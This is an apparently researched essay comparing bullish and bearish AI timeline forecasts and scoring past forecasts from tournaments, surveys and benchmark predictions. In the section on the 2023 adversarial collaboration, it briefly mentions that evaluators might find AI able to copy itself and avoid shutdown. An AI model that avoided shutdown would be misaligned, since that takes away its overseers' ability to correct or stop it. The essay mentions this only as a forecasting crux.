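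Scoring forecasts against outcomes is the most direct test, because selection and ignorance produce different errors. Suppose three benchmark scores turn out to be 50, 60 and 70. One group predicted 60, 70 and 80, and another predicted 40, 75 and 65. Both were wrong by 10 points on average. The first group was 10 points too high every time, as a group selected for optimism might be, and subtracting 10 points would make its forecasts perfect. The second group's errors average to zero, so it has no overall bias, but it knew less about how the scores would rank and wrongly put the second above the third.

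A group can therefore be selected for optimism and still know more than others. Distinguishing optimism from knowledge takes many questions, including some on which progress was slower than most people expected, because a bullish bias looks like knowledge when every surprise is faster progress.

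## Finding out what bullish and bearish forecasters disagree about

In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median year for AGI was 2031, while Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was about 2045. The two men might disagree about how fast AI is improving, whether good test scores mean it can do a job, or what happens once AI can do research. Splitting each timeline into parts shows where the extra years come from.

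### Splitting a timeline into parts

Most disputes concern how fast benchmark scores rise, how well benchmark success carries over to real work, how much AI speeds up its own development, or how fast the economy adopts it. Two imaginary forecasters might estimate the length of each step like this:

| Step | Bullish | Bearish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on benchmarks of AI research | 2 years | 2 years | 0 |
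| From those scores to doing a researcher's whole job | 2 years | 10 years | 8 |
| From automated research to AI that can do any office job | 1 year | 4 years | 3 |
| From then until AI does half of all office work | 5 years | 10 years | 5 |
| Total | 10 years | 26 years | 16 |

Half the gap between the two forecasts comes from a disagreement about how well success on benchmarks carries over to other work. If the bearish forecaster accepted the bullish estimate for that step alone, the bearish total would fall from 26 years to 18. The two agree about benchmarks, so we couldn't tell from next year's scores which of them was right.

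Real timelines are harder to split into steps, because the medians for the steps don't necessarily add up to the median for the total. Suppose two steps each have a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year. If the steps are independent, there is a 36% chance that both take one year, and the median total is 11 years. If the steps are always either both fast or both slow, the median total is two years.

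*Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) is an interview about the forecasts behind that scenario. Lifland said that if AI automated coding within a year, it would suggest that each increase in computing power and research adds a lot of capability, so the later steps in AI progress should be quick too.

Steps can also overlap. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gave even odds that AI would surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He expected adoption to take longer than that, so in most of the futures he imagines, AI becomes superhuman before the economy has finished adopting human-level AI.

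Sometimes much of a disagreement comes from forecasters' different estimates of a single number. When a reader asked why Lifland and Kokotajlo had different dates for the automated coder, the AI Futures Project first cited the current doubling time in their model, which Kokotajlo put at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Over ten doublings, that difference adds five months.

### Lifland's argument

Lifland's April 2025 forecast first estimated when AI would automate coding, then how long the step from there to AGI would take. For coding, he extrapolated METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. He also had to decide how long that horizon would need to be before a company could do without human programmers, and he told Filan that people disagree wildly about this.

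The required horizon matters less if each doubling takes less time than the one before, because AI's time horizon would then pass a month, a year and a century in quick succession. Lifland expects this because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. He also thinks going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, since planning and correcting mistakes help with tasks of any length. His original model gave this faster growth a 45% weight, and his newer one gives it about 90%. He admits that the belief depends little on past data and that the shape of the curve is very hard to set.

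He put AGI only a year after coding automation, because he thought AI that could do research would quickly improve itself. His median forecasts for AGI appear in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Median for AGI | Lifland's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | He thought people in AI safety were selected for short timelines |
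| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than he expected, including GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from his model, and high scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for superhuman coding |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
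| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |

Between 2021 and April 2025, his median moved 29 years earlier, about twice the gap between his median and Erdil's in April 2025. He moved it earlier partly because of high benchmark scores, then moved it back to a later date partly because of evidence from real programming.

### Erdil's argument

Erdil expects AI to go beyond what it can do now. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025), he criticized economists who forecast as if future AI would be a cheaper, better chatbot. He gave human-level AI at least a 10% chance by 2030. He took the human brain as proof that a good enough learning algorithm exists, and assumed that finding one would take between 10³⁰ computing operations (the top of his range for what people had already used) and 10⁴⁵ (his upper limit for evolution's search). If every power of ten in between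 is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 covers three of the 15, or 20%. He halved this to 10% because the method might be wrong.

A month later, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, and a 30% chance that this happens within ten. Erdil objected that people with short timelines extrapolate from a general sense of how impressive AI has become. No benchmark measures the ability to do remote jobs, so nobody knows how impressive AI must be to do them.

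Erdil preferred to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, whose chips run most AI. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely, and assumed that AI would have automated that work by the time Nvidia's annual revenue reached the same amount. At its past growth rate, Nvidia would reach it in seven to eight years. But internet companies' growth slowed tenfold after the dot-com boom, and in Erdil's preferred curve, Nvidia's growth rate falls by about 30% each time its revenue doubles.

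His claim that any slowdown at all would lead to multi-decade timelines is too strong. Suppose Nvidia needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year. If the growth rate stays constant, all seven take seven years. If it falls by 10% with each doubling, they take about ten years, and if it falls by 30%, they take 26. The total reaches two decades only if the growth rate falls by about a quarter or more with each doubling. His conclusion depends on how sharply growth slows, which will gradually become clear from Nvidia's quarterly accounts.

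Erdil also doubts that AI will soon speed up its own development, because a researcher's job is messier than writing code and faster thinking doesn't help much if the experiments still need scarce computing power. He gave about a 10% chance that, sometime in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

In *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025), Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu described what they thought benchmarks missed. AI already outperformed most software engineers on narrow coding tasks, but engineers still had to supervise it closely because it was unreliable and lost track of long projects. Training works best when a computer can grade the result, for example by running tests, but it's much harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain or whether the AI understood a customer's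 vague request. They therefore thought software engineering might be one of the first office jobs that AI partly automates and one of the last that it fully automates. All three work at Mechanize, which builds the kind of training environments they said were missing, so they had a commercial reason to stress this gap.

### Where the 14 years come from

According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between the two men is how well they think benchmarks measure progress toward HLMI, rather than how fast they expect scores to rise. Their own writing mostly supports this. Erdil thinks AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work. His date would therefore barely change if he came to agree that automated researchers would rapidly improve AI but still thought benchmarks were a poor measure of AI's ability to do real work. But if benchmark scores convinced him that AI research would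 be automated by 2030, he would have to expect other remote work to follow soon, even without rapid self-improvement.

Lifland's AGI date depends on both beliefs. If benchmark success carried over and AI did little to speed up research, he could still expect automated coding in 2030, but he would have less reason to expect AGI a year later.

Part of the gap also comes from their different milestones. Lifland's AGI milestone is met once an AI exists that can match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, even if few people use it yet. Erdil's revenue threshold implies that customers are already paying AI companies for most of the work, so his timeline also includes years of adoption.

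The evidence on whether benchmark success carries over to real work is mixed. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that they would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed. The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest dated from 2025, so this doesn't prove a lasting limit. For timelines, it matters more whether the gap is growing. Approval rates seemed to rise about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the best models of their time.

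Progress on ordinary office tasks looks steady. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used thousands of workers' evaluations to measure how often AI does text-based tasks acceptably. For tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if the trend continues, the rate will reach 88 to 97% for most text-based tasks by 2030. Even then, AI could do most tasks to a minimum standard without being able to replace a worker.

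By August 2026, the AI Futures Project also considered time horizons a weak guide. Its forecasters gave most weight to "coding uplift", how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. This is closer to a measure of real work, though it relies partly on employees' own estimates. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and thought full automation would correspond to about 20. In the simplest version of the method, uplift minus one doubles every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.2, growing from 0.2 to 19 would take 33 months. Even a large error about how useful AI is today therefore changes the date by only a year. Whether the doubling continues matters far more, and is closer to what Lifland and Erdil disagree about.

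### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, the same month the scenario *AI 2027* appeared. They later compared views with the *AI 2027* team in a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The *AI 2027* team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to bring gradual, year-on-year economic growth, as earlier technologies did. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan applies research on how innovations spread and predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

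On this view, the adoption step takes most of the years, so someone could hold it and still agree with Lifland about next year's benchmark scores. But the two sides also disagree about self-improvement, which AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls their biggest disagreement. Its authors expect AI to start a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years, and to become so capable that arguments about what it can't do no longer apply.

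Adoption might then be faster too. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most workplaces, partly because companies had to hire people to install and secure them. Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that AI able to do any office job could do this work itself and also train the staff. Regulation could still slow adoption, though he estimates that it has delayed the driverless-car company Waymo by only about five years. How long adoption takes therefore depends partly on how capable AI becomes in the meantime.

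According to the forum essay *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his mind if a general personal assistant that worked out of the box appeared in 2025 or 2026. This commitment is useful, but it needs a stated success rate, because two people could try the same assistant and disagree about whether it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in a guide to their "AI as Normal Technology" view that it's hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another. An earlier experiment suggests that people can understand each other's arguments quite well and still not change their minds.

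### Two months of argument about risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group were all domain experts, referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

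For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant. By the end, each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly converged. The concerned group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had given to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

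Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. These two estimates should average 25% when weighted by the chance of each outcome, and they do, because a person who expects their estimate to rise on average should raise it now.

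One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. Participants' answers implied that this question would narrow a typical gap by only 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most other good cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's were about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power. AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities, which commentators often discuss, were weak cruxes for both groups.

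These groups were defined by risk, so "concerned" and "skeptical" don't correspond to "bullish" and "bearish". The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Their timelines could still differ, since one person could expect such AI in 2035 and another in 2080 while both gave it about a 90% chance by 2100.

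For a more extreme milestone, when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Some skeptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many less common tasks would still need people. More generally, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what had happened to large mammals when humans arrived. Neither starting point is a prediction about 2030, which helps explain why near-term questions changed people's views so little.

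### A pilot on faster AI research

METR and FRI later ran a pilot that asked for forecasts under stated conditions, which METR published soon after GPT-5's release. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress by effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in algorithms. For example, a model that uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute.

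| Median forecast of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Assuming that AI reached that level reduced the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Participants could still disagree about how likely AI was to reach it, and their original disagreement could persist if it never did. Another condition, AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, was not very informative because many already expected this by 2027.

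The groups remained far apart on what faster research would do to society. They forecast four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and an increased risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume a threefold or tenfold speed-up, but the gap did not close. The experts generally thought that such a speed-up implied AGI and that AGI would change energy use massively. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

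Eight experts are too few to give reliable medians. If they were a random sample, the interval from their second-lowest to their second-highest answer would have a 93% chance of containing the median of all such experts. That interval covers most of their answers, and on several questions participants disagreed by factors of a thousand or more. The sample also wasn't random. METR chose people with research experience in AI or experience forecasting it, and only one had a doctorate in computer science. The convergence from 12 points to 2.5 could easily be luck. The gap on social effects is more convincing because it appeared on all four events and resembles the one in the 2023 collaboration, but its exact size is unreliable.

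### What the next few years can settle

Lifland and Erdil hardly disagree about benchmark scores, where new evidence can settle disputes within a year. New evidence can also do a lot to settle whether the scores carry over to real work, if forecasters say in advance what they expect. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher listed tasks from his own work and forecast when AI would do them well enough for him to use. He gave AI a 10% chance of reproducing an interactive website for a complex economic model on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. Lifland and Erdil would learn more from making such a list together than from another benchmark. Revenue is a slower test of Erdil's view. If one doubling takes a year, three take three years at a steady rate and about four and a half with his slowdown.

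Some forecasters are already changing their minds on this kind of evidence. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%, because of rapid progress on huge programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Erdil could accept that evidence and reply that most jobs don't consist of such tasks.

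Near-term evidence is less decisive about self-improvement. Measurements of coding uplift show how much AI helps while people still do much of the work. Bullish and bearish predictions differ most about what happens when there are far more AIs doing research than there is computing power for their experiments, and nobody has seen that yet.

Disagreements about slow adoption and social effects will last longest, because people can agree about AI's abilities in 2030 and still expect different things from companies and governments. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much accuracy on those questions should count in favor of the same people's forecasts for 2100.

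## Scoring forecasts made before 2024

Enough forecasts made before 2024 have resolved to compare the groups. Nearly everyone was too bearish on language models' benchmark scores, and superforecasters usually missed by more than AI experts did. Forecasters were often too bullish on computing power, research output and robots.

### Bias and accuracy

Forecasters are biased if their errors are consistently in one direction, and accurate if their errors are small. Suppose five of ten milestones happen. One forecaster gave every milestone a 50% chance. She has no bias, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide which milestones to prepare for. A second forecaster gave 80% to the five that happened and 40% to the five that didn't. Her forecasts averaged 60%, so she was ten points too bullish, but they are far more useful.

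When a forecaster predicts a number, such as a benchmark score, a test for bias can use her whole probability distribution. If she gave a 70% chance to scores below the actual one, the outcome fell at her 70th percentile. Over many questions, outcomes should be spread evenly across an unbiased forecaster's percentiles. If most fall above her 50th, AI usually did better than she expected, and she is too bearish.

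### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared error:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. As Metaculus explains, answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average. In the example above, the unbiased forecaster scores 0.25 and the bullish one scores 0.10.

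The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A probability of 100% scores 0, a probability of 50% scores −0.69, and the score has no lower limit.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a squared error of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Without squaring, the expected errors would be 0.42 and 0.30, so she would score better by exaggerating.

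Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Even someone who knows the true probabilities can expect a worse Brier score on events with a 30% chance (0.21) than on events with a 1% chance (0.01). Comparing two groups' scores is therefore misleading unless they answered the same questions.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance in 2022, and domain experts 8.6%.

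| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Squared error | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Log score | −3.77 | −2.45 |

The superforecasters' squared error is only about 14% larger than the experts', but their log score is about 54% further from zero. Squared error depends on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, and both forecasts were more than 90 percentage points too low, so both errors are close to the maximum of 1. The gap between two log scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities. The experts gave the event 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability, so their scores differ by the natural logarithm of 3.7, which is 1.3. A forecaster who had said 0.1% would have a squared error of 0.998, only slightly worse than the superforecasters', but a log score of −6.9.

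If AI had failed to win gold, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better than the experts. They would need about 17 such outcomes to make up for this one miss under the Brier score, and about 20 under the log score. Under both rules, then, 2.3% is a better forecast than 8.6% only for kinds of event that happen less than about one time in 20. The result of a single Olympiad is evidence for the experts' figure, but it can't show how often such events happen.

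### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Both forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then discussed their reasons in teams and revised their answers. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the four-month tournament did not materially change either side's views on the threats to humanity.

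The institute's publications give different sizes for the groups. Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams must be right if, as she also reports, 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament. The experts were not a representative sample of their fields, because the institute recruited some of them through organizations that work on existential risk.

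By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of the outcomes measured what AI could do. The MATH benchmark has competition mathematics problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| Probability given to the actual outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
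| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too bearish, the superforecasters more than the experts on every measure. If the four outcomes were independent, the whole set would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But they aren't independent, because improvements in the same language models drove all of them. Someone who underestimated those models would miss all four, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent outcomes would be.

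Over all the resolved questions, however, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group in the tournament beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Climate technology is one subject on which the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and were right only about AI. This could be because people choose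 fields they are enthusiastic about, or because the AI experts knew more than the superforecasters and the climate experts didn't. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

Educated members of the public did much worse than both groups. Their accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly the difference between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. This result covers all subjects together, so it doesn't show how well the public forecast AI.

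Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical participant. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that this median beat assuming no change, but none that it beat extending the trend.

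Accuracy on the short-run questions also had no clear link with views about long-run risk. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the danger from AI and other threats by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. Short-run skill may be unrelated to these beliefs, but 38 questions on many subjects measure each person's skill only roughly, which would hide a weak link.

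### The tournament's AGI forecasts

The superforecasters were also the more bearish group on AGI. One question used nearly the same tests as Metaculus's AGI question, but required the system to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play instead of having robotic abilities. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar reports the median answers as of the end of October 2022.

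| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year the system described above arrives | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts gave a year, and only five answered the question about Bostrom. The median for 2030 among experts of all kinds (12 to 15 people) was 3%, close to the superforecasters' answer. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the log scores will be −4.6 for the superforecasters and −2.4 for the AI experts. If he doesn't, both scores will be close to zero.

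A survey after the tournament suggests that these figures don't reflect settled opinions. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or that changes the world as profoundly. A straight line between their answers about Bostrom for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070. The different definitions might explain this gap, but not the answers about economic growth. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. For AI experts, the figures were 15% and 5%. An event can't be less likely by a later date, so at least some people in each group contradicted themselves.

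Superforecasters have since become much more bullish. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, they expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

Both groups in the tournament also expected spending on AI to grow slowly. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, they predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. The blog's author thought in 2023 that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. A reader of the tournament's full report noted that the experts had started with a much higher forecast and lowered it after discussion.

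The groups' forecasts were so low because they assumed that spending would grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* infers that superforecasters expected growth of 6.4 to 11% a year and experts 5.7 to 19.5%, whereas Epoch AI's range was 34 to 91.4%. Spending on a training run would rise from $60 million in 2022 to about $140 million in 2030 at 11% a year, and to more than $600 million at 34%, the slowest rate in Epoch's range. Anyone who expects progress to depend on computing power would get a much later timeline from the slower rate.

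### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, a year before the tournament, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group created MATH, commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. In June 2022, the best scores on two of the benchmarks were much higher than the forecasters had expected.

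| | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |

The forecasters had expected MATH scores to rise by about six percentage points, but the scores rose by 43. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely. AI also did somewhat better than forecast at recognizing actions in videos, but somewhat worse on a test that alters images to fool the system, so the forecasters weren't too bearish on every test.

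The miss on MATH would have looked smaller if the question had closed a day earlier, because the 50.3% result came out on the last day that counted. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this limit might have put the MMLU result outside his 90% range, but he was fairly sure his MATH forecast would have failed anyway.

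Another forecast had no such limit. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave about a 25% chance that it would be higher than 50.3%, but AI reached that score in 2022.

Steinhardt admitted that he would have done worse than the Hypermind forecasters, because he had found their MATH forecast surprisingly bullish. He thought most machine-learning researchers expected slower progress than he did, so they would probably have done worse still. He had no forecasts from them to check this against and relied on his impression from conversations.

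In July 2022, he published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. He was slightly too bullish on MATH and slightly too bearish on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar and, in his judgment, slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far above their range, even though they had four more weeks of information than he did.

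Steinhardt had warned that Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU, 72.5%, was too low. He calculated that just combining two existing techniques would produce 74.2%. His warning is better evidence of knowledge than a correct bullish forecast alone, because he gave a specific reason that others could check before the result was known.

He couldn't score the XPT forecasts in 2023 because the tournament had asked about 2024 and 2030, so he compared them with Metaculus's latest forecasts for 2024. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would be above the AI experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%. If both groups had judged their ranges well, all four figures should have been near 5%, so both probably expected too little progress, the superforecasters more so.

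Superforecasters gave very low forecasts for the MATH benchmark in the first stage of the tournament, with a 95th percentile of 55%, because they had missed the news that AI had just scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts later. The AI experts knew about the result from the start, which might be the main reason they did better.

Sarma and colleagues conclude from Steinhardt's work that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence for researchers is thin, since it comes from two benchmarks, Steinhardt's own forecasts and a small group of XPT experts. Steinhardt also thought that researchers willing to publish their forecasts, as he did, might be more accurate than their colleagues.

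### The Metaculus AI tournament

A larger set of forecasts shows that people erred in the opposite direction on measures of AI progress other than benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined questions that the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, on which Metaculus members competed for prizes. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. For each of these, he found where the outcome fell in the distribution of the combined forecast Metaculus showed when the question closed.

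| Type of question | Forecasts compared with outcomes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Number of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' value | Slightly too high, but consistent with no bias |

Across all the questions, the outcomes were spread evenly enough that Prieto found no evidence of bias, but this was because errors in different categories had canceled out. A different mix of questions would have made the same forecasters look bullish or bearish, so the overall finding depends as much on the choice of questions as on the forecasters.

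Prieto suggests that AI may improve quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. But he doubts that every question measured AI progress. One set concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

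The forecasts had no overall bias, but they were not very accurate. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this kind on Metaculus. On this version of the scale, higher is better, and spreading probability evenly over the possible range earns zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. Forecasts were no less accurate when the outcome was further away. Those that were too bullish usually missed by a wide margin, as the outcome was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

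The platform's record on yes-or-no questions about AI is also modest. Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its members' median forecast on 64 such questions, and 0.182 for a version that gives more weight to members with good records. A critic had called the members' forecasts close to chance because they scored 0.237 on a smaller set. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which luck alone produced a score worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, even when all the members' probabilities were exactly right. The score could therefore be due to hard questions rather than bad forecasting, but 64 questions aren't enough to tell.

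### Researchers' own forecasts of tasks

AI Impacts' surveys asked researchers when HLMI would arrive and when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay and winning at Angry Birds. Levermore (2023) scored the answers from 2016. He judged that AI had done ten of the tasks by February 2023 and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. To test for bias, Levermore moved every date earlier or later and rescored the forecasts.

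| Version of the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| Actual forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every task comes 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every task comes 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The researchers' forecasts would have been worse if they had been more bullish or more bearish, so they had no clear bias overall. The results for small shifts may mean less than the table suggests, because Levermore rounded each forecast down to one of the three probabilities in the survey. For example, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of answering factual questions better than an expert within five years. Changing this to six years puts it past his cutoff of 5.5 years, so the forecast drops from 50% to 10%.

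A score of 0.21 is also less impressive than it sounds. AI achieved ten of the 32 tasks, or 31%, and a forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance would have scored 0.215. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, however. The researchers did have some idea which tasks were easier, because shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But this knowledge only just made up for their confident mistakes.

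The researchers were too bearish about language and programming and too bullish about games and robots. By Levermore's rounding, they gave only a 10% chance to six of the tasks that AI had done, including writing simple Python programs, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions, and a 50% chance to four that it hadn't, which were three kinds of video game and folding laundry. The two kinds of error largely canceled out, as in the Metaculus tournament.

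Whether AI has done a task is also partly a matter of opinion. According to Rethink Priorities, where Levermore worked, changing his verdict on two tasks moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The table of forecasts shows that the whole change comes from one task, in which AI explains its moves in a game. Researchers had given the other task, winning at StarCraft, a 50% chance, so it adds the same squared error whether or not AI has done it.

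Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities version of the survey, because the first date in the fixed-years version was still three years away. For at least some tasks, the fixed-years answers would have made researchers look more bearish. For example, respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years when asked for a date, but a 27.5% chance when asked how likely it was within ten years.

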